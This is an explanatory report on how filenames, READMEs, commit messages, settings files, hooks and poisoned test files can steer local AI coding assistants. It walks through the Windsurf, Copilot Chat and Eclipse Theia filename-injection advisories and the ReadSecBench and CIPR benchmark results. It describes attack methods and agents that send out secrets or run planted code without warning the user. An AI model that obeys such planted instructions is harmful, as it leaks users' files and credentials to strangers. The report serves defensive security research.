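# How filenames, READMEs, commit messages, settings files and archives can steer AI assistants on a user's own computer

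## What a local assistant reads when it opens a folder

A local assistant is an AI system that runs on the user's own machine with access to its files, and often to its command line and network. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the agents inside Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The language model itself can run on a provider's servers even while the assistant edits files on the user's machine, as Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* notes. The harness runs on the user's machine and is the ordinary software around the model that gathers text for it, runs tools and requests the user's approval.

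Programmers often open folders made by strangers. Typically the folder is a repository, which is a project folder together with its recorded history, usually managed by the program Git. People copy, or "clone", repositories from hosting sites such as GitHub. Cloned code has always been able to do harm when someone runs it. Assistants add a different risk, because a file name, an introductory note or a line describing an old change, which used to have no effect until a person read it, may now go into a model that can run commands.

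### From opening the folder to the first answer

Suppose a user clones an unfamiliar project, starts an assistant in its folder and types "help me get started with this project". The assistant is an agent, which Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define as a language model running in a loop towards a goal, with tools for interacting with its surroundings. The harness, the program that runs this loop, sends the model some text. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user, then adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

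A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers. According to Microsoft's *Understand context in AI agents*, this usually includes the conversation so far, files from the folder, tool output, and custom instructions.

Much of what a local assistant can read is available before the user types anything. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, starting Claude Code in a folder gives it access to the files there and in subfolders, to any command the user could run, and to the state of the Git repository. That state includes the current branch (a named line of work), changes not yet saved to the history, and recent commits, which are saved changes with their authors' messages. Claude Code also loads the project's instruction file, a text file that tells AI assistants how to behave there. Anthropic's format is CLAUDE.md, but Claude Code can instead read AGENTS.md, which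 several vendors' assistants use. The user does not have to mention or attach the file, according to Anthropic's support pages. Further instruction files in subfolders load when the model reads something nearby. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular and 50.2% of the less popular repositories in a sample of 1,000, all of which had already received contributions from AI agents.

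Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with representative sizes. About 7,850 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) load before the user's request, which takes up only 45. More than half of the preloaded text is the system prompt, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model. The project's CLAUDE.md, which the user may never have opened, adds 1,800 tokens, forty times the length of the request. The branch name, the list of unsaved changes and the recent commits are included at the end of the system prompt. None of this preloaded text appears in the terminal. Later, when the model opens a source file, it receives the contents (2,400 tokens in the example), but the terminal shows only one line with the file's name.

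*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the items that Codex gives the model, in order. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. The first item is a developer message about file permissions, network access and when to ask for consent. Optional developer instructions from the user's own settings follow. Two messages with the role "user" come next. One contains instructions that the harness has collected from several places, and the other names the current folder and the command-line program in use. The user's typed request comes last. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex collects these instructions from AGENTS.md files, which it reads before it does any work, starting with the user's own and then going from the top of the project down to the current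 folder. Text by the project's authors therefore has the same rank as the user's request. Claude Code does something similar, adding CLAUDE.md to the session as a user message after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's glossary.

Poolside, which makes another coding assistant, documents a chat mode that uses the branch name, recent commits and, in some editors, a list of the project's files and folders. Claude Code and Codex get most file names later, when the model lists or searches the files.

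That step comes quickly in the example, because a model asked to help someone get started will look around the folder. It will probably open the README, the introductory text that most projects keep at the top level. In Bolin's worked example, the model requests this file, and the harness adds its contents to the context and queries the model again. Every later query includes the earlier conversation, and the README with it, until the harness condenses the conversation to save room.

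### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

By now the context holds the vendor's rules, the project's instruction file, a few commit messages, a README and one line from the user. Roles and markers separate these parts, but they are only labels within a single sequence of tokens. The model learns in training to take the labels into account, but nothing outside the model stops it from acting on a sentence that appears in the wrong part of the context.

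Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the problem to this mixture of instructions and data in 2025. It compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model takes both in as ordinary text.

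Even with better labels, the model would have to judge whether a particular instruction serves the user's purpose, while knowing little about who wrote it. The user in the example wants the assistant to follow the project's directions, and a README that explains how to install the project is both data and a list of instructions. An assistant that never obeyed anything found in a file would be of little use here.

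In indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material that a model reads while working, and the model follows them although the user never gave them. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text comes from whoever is typing to the model. Unit 42 demonstrated the indirect form with a file of posts scraped from the social network X, one of which contained planted instructions. The researchers attached the file and asked a coding assistant for a program to analyse the posts. The resulting program included a backdoor, a hidden function that would fetch a command from an attacker's server and run it, disguised as a way to collect additional data. A person still had to run the code, but the researchers noted that an assistant with access to the command line would probably have needed even less from the user.

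Microsoft's current VS Code manual page, *Workspace Trust*, warns that an agent could pull any file into its context, which could "theoretically" result in a prompt injection attack. Unit 42's demonstration suggests that "theoretically" understates the risk.

### Text that persuades a model and settings that a program obeys

File names, prose and recorded history can do harm only through the model. Planted text "persuades" the model in the sense that it makes a certain output more likely, but the action happens only if the model then requests it from the harness. The same text may work on one model and fail on another, or work once and fail on the second try.

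Robbes and colleagues distinguish a repository's guidance files, which influence how an agent behaves, from its configuration files, which switch features on and record what the agent may do without asking. Configuration files can also cause programs to run. The clearest example is a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or the end of a file edit. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends hooks because they do not depend on the model to run them. VS Code has "tasks", which can run scripts, and everyone who clones the repository also gets the task definitions. Some VS Code project settings contain the path of a program to launch. A project can also list MCP servers, helper programs that give an assistant extra tools, along with the command that starts each one. Many of these settings are in dotfiles, which are files or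 folders whose names start with a dot and which most file browsers hide.

Git also has hooks, and Git rather than the harness may run them. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code, in the mode where it consults the user, asks before the model changes to another folder and uses Git there, because running Git in a new folder can execute that folder's hooks. Even a request for a project's status, which appears only to read files, can start a program.

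Better training may help a model resist a hostile README, but it doesn't stop a hook, which runs regardless of the model's output. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so text in an instruction file can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows. A project's settings file can change what is allowed by listing commands that need no approval, although Claude Code applies that list only once the user has trusted the folder.

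Both routes, persuasive text and settings, are forms of social engineering, in which an attacker gets someone with access to misuse it by deceiving them about who is asking or what they are agreeing to. With persuasive text, the attacker deceives the model, much as an office fraudster deceives an employee. The model has the access and treats a stranger's sentence as part of its job. With settings, the attacker deceives a person, who takes the folder for an ordinary project and clicks "trust". The program then does what its manual describes. The two routes can overlap, since a model that has picked up a planted instruction may still need a person to approve the command it proposes.

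### Workspace trust, approval prompts and sandboxes

Workspace trust is a dialog that asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors before the program switches on some of its features. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explained that the dialog asks about authors because VS Code cannot tell whether code is malicious, whereas the user knows where it came from. The announcement recommended a definite no for code from "some random person on the internet". That is sound advice, but it rules out much of what people use GitHub for, and a user may well open a stranger's folder to find out whether it deserves trust.

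VS Code now opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner instead of a trust dialog. According to Microsoft, this mode disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, project settings and extensions. Claude Code shows a trust dialog in interactive sessions but never in scripted runs. Codex, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, ignores a project's settings files, hooks and rules until the user trusts the project, and even then refuses a few settings, such as those that would redirect credentials. Gemini CLI has a comparable dialog, which Google's *Trusted Folders* describes as disabled by default. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to check tasks, hooks and the commands of MCP servers before trusting a project, because its servers can then start without further confirmation. People disagree about whether trusting a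 folder should also count as consent to whatever its text gets a model to do.

An approval prompt asks for the user's consent before the assistant takes a particular action. In Claude Code, it shows a short description, the exact command, and options to allow it once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse. Claude Code normally lists folders and prints files without asking, so the example session could reach the README, with the commit messages and the instruction file already loaded, before the user had approved anything beyond the folder itself. Current versions also ask less often about later actions. According to Anthropic's security page, sessions now start by default in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. If the user keeps this default, an attacker often has to get past that model rather than the user.

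A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on which files, programs and network addresses the assistant can reach. Microsoft distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a running process can access, from approval, which determines whether an action can run without asking the user. The sandbox's limits apply whether or not the user trusts the people who wrote the folder's contents. VS Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Other checks govern the built-in file tools, and the sandbox does not block outgoing network traffic unless the user configures it to.

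### The channels

The table lists the places where a stranger's material can enter. Issues and pull requests (problem reports and proposed changes) are stored on the hosting site, not in the folder, but assistants fetch them during ordinary work. The times given are typical and vary by product.

| Channel | Who can write it | Does a person normally see it? | What acts on it | When it is read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
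| File, folder and branch names | The project's authors and accepted contributors | Yes, but few people read every name | The model | At the start, or when the model lists or searches files |
| README, code comments and other text | The project's authors and accepted contributors | The README often, most other files rarely | The model | When the model opens the file |
| Commit messages | Anyone whose changes are in the history | Only on looking through the history | The model | Recent ones at the start in some products, others on request |
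| Issues and pull requests | On most public projects, anyone with an account | Yes, on the hosting site | The model | When the assistant fetches them |
| Instruction files | The project's authors and accepted contributors | Seldom, since they load without being displayed | The model | At the start, or on reaching a subfolder |
| Project settings, tasks, hooks and MCP server lists | The project's authors and accepted contributors | Seldom, since many are dotfiles | The harness or the editor | On opening or trusting the folder, then at set moments |
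| Git's own settings and hooks | Whoever prepared the folder; an ordinary clone does not copy them | Almost never | Git | Whenever a program runs Git there |
| Downloaded documents | Whoever made the document | The displayed page, though not always all of its text | The model | When the model opens the document |

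## Filenames that entered the prompt in Copilot Chat and Windsurf

In 2025 two products automatically added the names of files in the open folder to the user's prompt, without the model having to list or search them. The security company Tenable published an advisory on each that October. *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* covers Windsurf, a code editor built on VS Code that has its own assistant. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* covers Copilot Chat, the assistant that GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, offers inside VS Code. Both advisories describe demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on users.

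### What the tests did

Each test used a folder containing a text file whose name was worded as a request to any AI assistant. The name directed the model to the file's contents, which held the harmful instructions. The harness sent the file name to the model along with the user's message. The user did not have to open, select or mention the file, and in the Copilot Chat test the message was only a greeting.

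In the prompt that Tenable captured from Copilot Chat, the harness had "escaped" the filename, which means marking characters that have a special meaning so that a program treats them as plain text. Ordinary input cleaning like this protects programs that look for those characters, but it does not help much here because a language model responds to the words, which escaping doesn't change.

Tenable tested Windsurf 1.10.7 on a Mac, using Windsurf's own SWE-1 model in the mode that lets the assistant edit files. The user asked for help getting started with the project. The planted file contained a request, presented as a routine check, for details such as the user name, the operating system, the folder's location and the contents of the current file. The model responded by opening a web page the researchers controlled. A tool for reading web pages can also send information out, because the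 request for a page can carry data to whoever runs the site. Windsurf ran the tool without asking the user for approval.

The flaw, CVE-2025-36730, has a severity of 4.6 out of 10 (medium) on version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025) also gives a version 3 score of 3.5 (low). HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) supports the finding about missing approvals with a separate test, in which Windsurf read a planted README and sent out a secret stored in the project, even with automatic execution turned off.

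The Copilot Chat test used version 0.28.0 in agent mode with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The planted file presented a script in the folder as a setup step, and the script sent a harmless system file to a website. Some actions required the user's approval, but Tenable argued that users may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script would look plausible in many projects.

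The method sometimes failed, which the researchers attributed to randomness in the model or to other protections. They did not report how often in their advisory. Occasional failures offer little protection because an attacker can put the same folder in front of many people. The technology news site The Stack reported that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model in his own tests of Copilot Chat, but could still trick it reliably.

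Tenable rated this flaw medium too. The worst outcome was more serious in Copilot Chat, because a script can do whatever the user can do, but a person normally had to approve it first. The attack demonstrated on Windsurf leaked information and needed no consent beyond the user's earlier decision to trust the folder. Windsurf's design was more clearly at fault, since one more approval prompt would have shown the user what was about to happen.

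### Three months of correspondence

Tenable wrote to Windsurf on 15 July 2025. Windsurf replied on 23 July, after a second message, and asked Tenable to use HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Tenable was unable to use it, so Windsurf accepted email instead. On 18 August Windsurf said the bug was in its priority queue. On 5 September it said it was still thinking through a solution and believed some mitigations were already in place. Tenable suggested the same day that the web-reading tool should require approval. It wrote twice more in October, recorded no reply, and published its finding on 14 October, when no fix was available. HiddenLayer, which had reported its own finding to Windsurf on 1 August, had received no response by mid-September.

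The Copilot Chat report took longer to reach the right team. Tenable contacted GitHub on 9 July, and GitHub also insisted that the report go through HackerOne. On 6 August the researchers noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that its security policy directed reports to Microsoft's Security Response Center. They submitted the finding there that day. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video, but the researchers didn't see the request until they logged in on 4 September. They reproduced the behaviour with a recent version and sent a video on 10 September.

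Microsoft decided on 3 October that this was not a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the intended design of workspace trust. Tenable sent Microsoft a draft of its advisory on 20 October and said it had reproduced the problem again that afternoon. Two days later, Microsoft said it was sharing the information with its engineers. The advisory states that there will be no fix, so the flaw may still be present.

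### A third case in Eclipse Theia

Filenames have also steered the assistant in Theia, an open-source code editor from the Eclipse Foundation. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names*, versions before 1.71.0 gave the model file and folder names without distinguishing them from system instructions. Piotr Ryciak, who reported the flaw, showed that a folder name could set off an attack. The victim only had to clone a repository, open it and send a chat message, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features*. An attacker could combine the planted name with other weaknesses in Theia to leak data or run commands.

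OSV's *CVE-2026-44688* (2026) gives this flaw in Theia a severity of 8.4, or high. Windsurf's flaw scored 4.6. The scores differ only because the assessors rated the consequences for the user's system high for Theia and low for Windsurf. Both scores assume a local attack of low complexity that needs no special privileges but does need the user to do something, so the gap is little guide to how easily either attack works.

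Theia's maintainers treated the problem as a vulnerability and addressed it partly with workspace trust. Before version 1.71.0, the AI features that the attack relied on also worked in folders the user had not trusted. Eclipse Theia's *Workspace Trust in the Theia IDE* explains that Theia now disables all of them in untrusted folders, where the user can still browse files, read code, search and view the history. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-22551*, an entry on the related data leak, states that this mitigates the documented attack.

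### Does workspace trust answer prompt injection?

Theia's fix gives Microsoft's argument some support. On this view, a crafted filename doesn't violate the product's security guarantees, because someone who trusts a folder has accepted that its tasks and extensions may run code. An attacker then has other ways in and hardly needs the filename. Declining trust also works, since Tenable confirmed that Windsurf's AI chat is unavailable in a folder the user has declined to trust.

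Copilot Chat still asks for approval inside trusted folders. Those requests would serve no purpose if trusting a folder meant consenting to anything its text could get a model to do, which implies that the user has agreed to something narrower.

The question about authors is also poorly suited to file names. In its explanation to Tenable, Microsoft described a user manually adding a malicious file, but Tenable had pointed out that the file could be in the repository before the victim clones it. A project's trusted maintainers may have accepted it from an outside contributor. It could also arrive in a later update, after the user has answered the question. Eclipse Theia, which largely follows VS Code's model, remembers in future sessions that the user granted trust.

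Microsoft's other guidance also doesn't treat trust as a complete answer. A user could complete every check that Microsoft recommends before granting trust without reading any unusual file names. The same guide warns that completing a checklist does not eliminate the risk of prompt injection. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* acknowledges that an injected conversation can expose confidential files or run code without the user's explicit consent. These positions are consistent if Microsoft uses "vulnerability" to mean the failure of a boundary that it undertook to enforce. That definition determines who has to issue a fix, but it doesn't make the user of a trusted folder safer.

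Windsurf claimed only that workspace trust "somewhat" mitigates the problem. Tenable answered that declining trust "effectively prevents AI coding assistant from functioning as an AI coding assistant". If so, people can't safely have the assistant inspect a project before deciding whether to trust it, and someone who only wants a summary of the code has to accept everything else that trust enables.

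This objection applies to inspection by the assistant, but not to all inspection. A person can still read an untrusted folder, and a file name addressed to an AI assistant stands out to anyone who sees it. However, large projects contain thousands of files in nested folders, and few people will read every name.

As a compromise, an assistant could be allowed to read an untrusted folder but not to run commands or reach the network. A planted filename might still distort the assistant's summary, but it could not make the assistant send files away. Neither vendor's trust dialog offered this option. Tenable proposed a more limited safeguard to Windsurf, an approval prompt before the web-reading tool runs.

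Windsurf's "somewhat" therefore describes the dialog better than Microsoft's answer. The dialog protects people who decline, provided it appears before anything in the folder takes effect, which has not been true of every product. Once people accept, it does nothing about file names, and they depend on the model to resist instructions in those names and on any remaining approvals.

### What has changed since

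VS Code now opens unfamiliar folders in Restricted Mode by default. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026) quotes a developer who highly doubted that VS Code would ever open everything in Restricted Mode and expected that doing so would confuse users. But he did file requests to reword the trust dialog and to stop offering trust for system folders and temporary directories.

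The new default strengthens Microsoft's case, because users must now take a deliberate step to grant trust instead of answering a question that blocks their work. But the default controls when the assistant becomes available, not what text the model receives after that, and people who want the assistant's help still have a reason to grant trust early.

Windsurf has changed more. Cognition (2026), the company that now develops it, renamed the editor Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026. Since 29 July, Restricted Mode has disabled every agent in the editor. On 8 September, Cognition removed Cascade, Windsurf's original assistant, leaving Devin Local as the only agent. Cognition says that Devin Local, in its default mode, asks for approval before it fetches a web page or runs a shell command, unless a rule already allows the action. Tenable had proposed essentially the same thing in September 2025.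 The buttons for allowing or rejecting a web fetch did not appear consistently until an update on 28 October 2026.

Users can still weaken or remove this protection. Cognition's *Permissions* describes an option, offered in the approval prompt for a single page, that allows all later web fetches. Another mode lets a fast model approve fetches that it classifies as clearly safe. Fetches also run without a prompt in an optional sandbox. According to Cognition's *Devin Local*, the sandbox can restrict which internet domains the agent can reach, so the protection there depends on how strict the list of domains is.

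Cascade is still available in the Windsurf plugins for other editors. According to Cognition's *Web and Docs Search in Windsurf Plugins*, plugin users can permanently approve a single page or allow all requests, but an administrator can require manual approval of every page.

Cognition's release notes up to 12 November 2026 don't mention a fix for instructions in file names, so developers should assume that a planted name can still reach the model. The company has mostly closed the route for sending data out without the user's approval, at least in the editor's default mode.

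### General file organisers

All three published cases involve code editors. Nobody appears to have published a comparable case for an assistant that tidies ordinary folders, though such assistants exist. Slashdot's *New Agent Workspace feature comes with security warning from Microsoft* describes Copilot Actions, a Windows agent that can rename files and request access to six common folders, including Documents and Downloads. Microsoft warns in its documentation that malicious instructions in documents or applications could trick such an agent into sending data out.

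The lack of a published case is little reassurance, because an agent that sorts or renames files has to read their names, and strangers chose many of the names in a typical Downloads folder. A user asked whether they trust "the authors" would find it hard to answer, because each file in the folder may have a different author.

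## README instructions, setup scripts and tests

An extra step in a setup guide looks less odd than a file name addressed to an AI assistant, because a setup guide is already a list of steps. A typical README has steps for installing packages, running a script and filling in a settings file, and a user who types "get this project running" wants the assistant to do all of them.

READMEs are harder to defend against than file names. An assistant has to know what files are called but never needs to obey their names, so it could ignore instructions in them and remain almost as useful. Ignoring instructions in READMEs would make it much less useful, a problem that Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, call the "Trusted Executor Dilemma".

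Ordinary installers download programs, read files in the user's home folder and contact remote servers. A harmful setup step may do the same things for a different purpose, so the assistant can't rely on appearance to tell them apart.

An attacker doesn't have to own a project to plant such a step in it. Kao and colleagues describe one attacker who publishes a repository and promotes it on developer forums, and another who adds a malicious sentence to a popular project's documentation, which reviewers may check less closely than code. In both cases the attacker edits a text file and needs no access to the victim's computer.

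Harmful code can also be in a setup script or test suite that the README tells people to run. The README then doesn't need to contain any unusual instructions. When the user asks the assistant to run the tests, the harmful code runs too, whether or not the model has read it. An approval prompt helps less than one might expect, because it shows an ordinary command and not the harmful code in the files that the command runs.

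### How often agents followed planted steps

Kao and colleagues built a test set called ReadSecBench to measure the risk from text alone. They collected 500 READMEs from GitHub, 100 each from projects in Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript, and made a second version of each with a planted instruction that would expose private data. One person inserted each instruction and two others independently reviewed it. The three largely agreed on whether the instructions were plausible for their READMEs, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

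The researchers then gave the READMEs to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent could read files, use the command line and reach the internet. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent sent the private data to an external server. Refusals and uploads of the wrong file counted as failures. They ran each experiment three times, using a random 200 of the 500 READMEs, and averaged the results.

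The agent sent the data in up to 85% of runs, but the rate was far lower under some conditions, and some of the finer comparisons rest on only seven runs each. The result also comes from an old model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which dates from early 2025 and which Anthropic has replaced several times since.

The problem persists in newer models. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration in which README text helped lead Claude Code, with models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, to run a harmful program. The demonstration shows that this can happen but not how often, so we can't infer from it how far the 85% has fallen.

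There are some signs of progress against cruder attempts. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, was found to have added an instruction telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, according to the AI Now Institute, but other agents did not. The case shows a limit of trust dialogs that ask about a folder's authors, because the instruction came from the project's real maintainer, whom users had good reason to trust.

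Kao and colleagues also tested four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simulation with 150 READMEs for each. In 46% to 79% of cases, the models requested an action that would have leaked data. These rates are not comparable with the 85%, because no file had to leave a real computer, but they make it unlikely that the weakness was specific to one company's training.

The same goes for the programs around the models. All four agent systems that the researchers examined tried to carry out the planted instructions, but only Anthropic's completed the theft. One of the others, OpenDevin, found the right file and issued a working command to send it away, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers call this "a capability gap, not a security gap", which is a fair description of the model. For the user, though, the sandbox provided security by keeping the file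 on the computer, and blocking the network is a normal way to do that.

### What readers and scanners missed

People may also miss planted steps. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people aged 23 to 30 from a European university to review three READMEs each. All had technical backgrounds and some experience of using READMEs. None of them identified a planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews.

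In just over half of the reviews, the reader did not comment on the planted text. In another 40%, the reader criticised only its grammar or phrasing. In the remaining three, the reader said vaguely that something seemed inappropriate but did not identify the instruction.

The study's weakness is the task the researchers set, which was to find sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing to make the README clearer and more complete. They deliberately did not mention security, since a warning would have prompted people to look harder than they normally do. The result therefore shows what proofreaders overlook. Someone about to install a stranger's software on a work laptop might be more suspicious, and someone asked to look for an attack almost certainly would be. Fifteen people from one university are also too few to support the conclusion that planted instructions are "undetectable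 by humans", even with the researchers' qualification about natural conditions.

Still, the ordinary case is probably worse than the study in one respect, because the participants read the documents, whereas a user who hands the setup to an assistant may never open the README.

Software could read the READMEs instead. The researchers tested 12 scanners, which they describe as rule-based, from LLM Guard, ProtectAI's toolkit for screening text sent to or from a model. They also asked six language models, in a single question, whether each README was safe and why. The table gives the share of documents that each detector flagged. Eight of the scanners, which look for things such as toxic language or competitors' names, caught no planted instructions.

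| Detector | Type | Harmless READMEs flagged | READMEs with planted instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize | Scanner | 90% | 100% |
| BanCode | Scanner | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings | Scanner | 70% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | Scanner | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | Model | 0% | 90% |
| o3 | Model | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model | 0% | 80% |
| o3-mini | Model | 0% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model | 0% | 30% |
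| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Model | 10% | 0% |

The scanners failed for simple reasons. Anonymize looks for names, email addresses and similar details, which many READMEs contain. BanCode looks for code, which nearly every setup guide contains. By default, BanSubstrings flags a short list of words that includes "test" and "hello". The scanner made specifically for prompt injection was no more likely to flag poisoned documents than harmless ones.

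False alarms matter so much because most documents are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one README in a thousand contained a planted instruction. A scanner that flags 90% of harmless files would produce about 900 false alarms for every planted instruction it found, and people would soon switch it off. Even a false-alarm rate of 1%, which a small test could easily miss, would mean about ten false alarms for each planted instruction found.

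Kao and colleagues conclude that neither the scanners nor the models detect planted instructions reliably without an unacceptable number of false alarms. The figures support this for the scanners, but it is too harsh on the models. Five of the six models raised no false alarms, and three of those five caught at least 80% of the planted instructions. The models did miss attacks, however, and in another version of the test none flagged more than 30% of the poisoned documents. Newer models did not always do better, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also ran the agent in the main experiment, caught far fewer attacks than its predecessor.

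The researchers used one short question and no examples, and they acknowledge that a better prompt might improve the results. Attackers can also improve their methods. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found that attackers can get past many published defences by adjusting their text to them. If a vendor ships a detector to everyone, an attacker can test a document against it before publishing.

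### Why running the tests is riskier than fixing a bug

When an assistant runs a project's tests, it runs the project's code. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the risk from a project containing harmful code depends on what the user asks for. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), consists of 20 real projects, including the JavaScript library React and the Python library Requests, in which the researchers planted harmful code. They put the code in files that a setup or test run would execute, whereas ReadSecBench relied on prose that the agent had to act on.

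The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model version. The researchers gave it four tasks: installing and building the project, running its tests, fixing a reported bug and adding a requested feature. They put the harmful code in a file that controls how the project is built for the setup task, and in a test file for the other three. They combined the four tasks with four ways of phrasing the request and three sets of extra instructions, making 48 combinations. They tested each combination on all 20 projects, with two ways of planting the code in each, for 1,920 runs in all.

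The researchers measured two rates. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the assistant carried out the planted action, counted here as the researchers' mock server receiving a secret file. The alert rate is the share in which the assistant warned the user or refused. Another model, GPT-4o, identified alerts from the session records. In a sample of 192 sessions, GPT-4o and human reviewers each counted 20 alerts, although they disagreed about a few sessions.

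Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of the runs in which the user asked for the tests, compared with 24.9% for setup, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Running the tests was therefore about five times as dangerous as fixing a bug. (Zhu and colleagues put the ratio at 4.5, but their own rates give 5.3.)

Codex was no more careful when fixing bugs than in other tasks. It raised an alert in only 1.3% of bug-fixing runs and 1.5% of feature runs, compared with 9.4% of test runs and 34.9% of setup runs. When Codex fixes a bug, it reads and edits selected files and may run only a few of the tests, so in many runs the user was safe only because Codex happened not to execute the planted code.

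Codex raised few alerts in test runs even though it usually read the planted file. In the runs without extra instructions, it read the file in 72.3% of test runs and 86.4% of setup runs. Among the runs where it read the file, it raised an alert in 11.3% of test runs and 35.7% of setup runs. Zhu and colleagues argue that the task changes how the model interprets similar content. In their view, Codex treats a build file as something to check during setup, but treats test files as something it has to get working when asked to make the tests pass.

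In one example, Codex was asked to set up axios, a JavaScript library. It noticed suspicious code in the build file and gave a warning before running anything. When asked to run the tests, it read the poisoned test file, ran the tests, tried to fix whatever failed and ran them again, without mentioning the planted code.

This account is plausible, but the experiment can't fully confirm it because the harmful code was in a different file in each task. Odd code may stand out more in a short build file than among test code, which often starts servers and makes network requests for legitimate reasons. To separate the two explanations, both tasks would have to involve the same file.

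A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that when Codex did not read the planted file, the attack still succeeded in about 27% of test runs and roughly half of setup runs, though far fewer setup runs fell into this group. Almost every alert came from a run in which Codex had read the file. A model that inspects files carefully can therefore protect the user only if it opens the right one before it runs anything.

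### Terse requests and security rules

Zhu and colleagues studied whether the way people phrase requests affects safety. They gathered requests posted on the social networks X and Xiaohongshu, sorted 635 of them into styles, and had a model rewrite each task in three of those styles: one chatty and vague, one full of typing errors, and one extremely terse.

Only the terse style made a statistically significant difference. Attacks succeeded in 20.5% of runs with terse requests and 25.8% of runs with plainly worded ones. After adjusting for the task and the extra instructions, the odds of success were 29% lower with terse requests, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 49%. Since the researchers compared three styles with the plain one, a result this close to the significance threshold could easily be a fluke.

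The paper also gives two incompatible explanations for the effect of underspecified requests on Codex. The first, suggested with the main results, is that Codex explores the project more thoroughly and comes across the poisoned files. The second, given in the case study, is that Codex simply does less. The evidence favours the second. Terse requests barely changed how often Codex read the planted file (82.5% of runs, compared with 83.9%), and they did not raise the alert rate. In one keyboard software project, Codex made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands when given the plain request. When given the terse one, it made 37 tool calls, ran two test commands and stopped before it reached the harmful code. A short request is therefore no defence, since it may just mean that the assistant tests its own work less.

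Adding explicit security rules is easy, and it raised the alert rate in tests, but it did not clearly reduce successful attacks. Some runs came with ordinary "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular jobs. Others had the same skills plus rules that, for example, prohibited running unverified code or required confirmation before a network request. With the rules, the alert rate rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and it was about the same, 22.6%, in runs with no extra instructions.

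According to Zhu and colleagues, the model often raised the alert while the harmful code was running or afterwards, when the file had already left the computer. They recommend that the harness stop the session as soon as the model raises an alert. This would protect the file only if the alert came before it was sent.

The rules also fit the task poorly. All of a stranger's tests are unverified code, so a model that took the rule about unverified code literally would have to refuse the user's request. The rule about confirming network requests had a different problem. The model only asked for the tests to run, and the planted code contacted the server, so the model never made a network request that it could ask someone to confirm. Codex also had permission to do everything without asking, so nobody was there to confirm one. The study therefore can't show how much approval prompts would have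 helped.

Results varied somewhat between tasks. When the rules were added to the ordinary skills, the attack success rate in setup runs fell from about 26% to 19%, and the alert rate rose from about 31% to 43%. In test runs, the attack success rate fell from about 49% to 43%. Each figure comes from about 160 runs, so chance could account for much of the difference, but the pattern makes sense because a rule about checking code has more effect when the model is already inclined to check. Adding such rules will probably produce more warnings but may not prevent many thefts.

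### Differences between assistants

Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs without extra instructions on a newer model, GPT-5.5, and on two other assistants, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table includes the share of tasks each one completed, because an assistant that does less work has fewer chances to run something harmful.

| Assistant and model | Attack success, all tasks | Attack success, running tests | Alert rate, running tests | Tasks completed |
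|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 36.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 41.9% | 10.6% | 29.1% |
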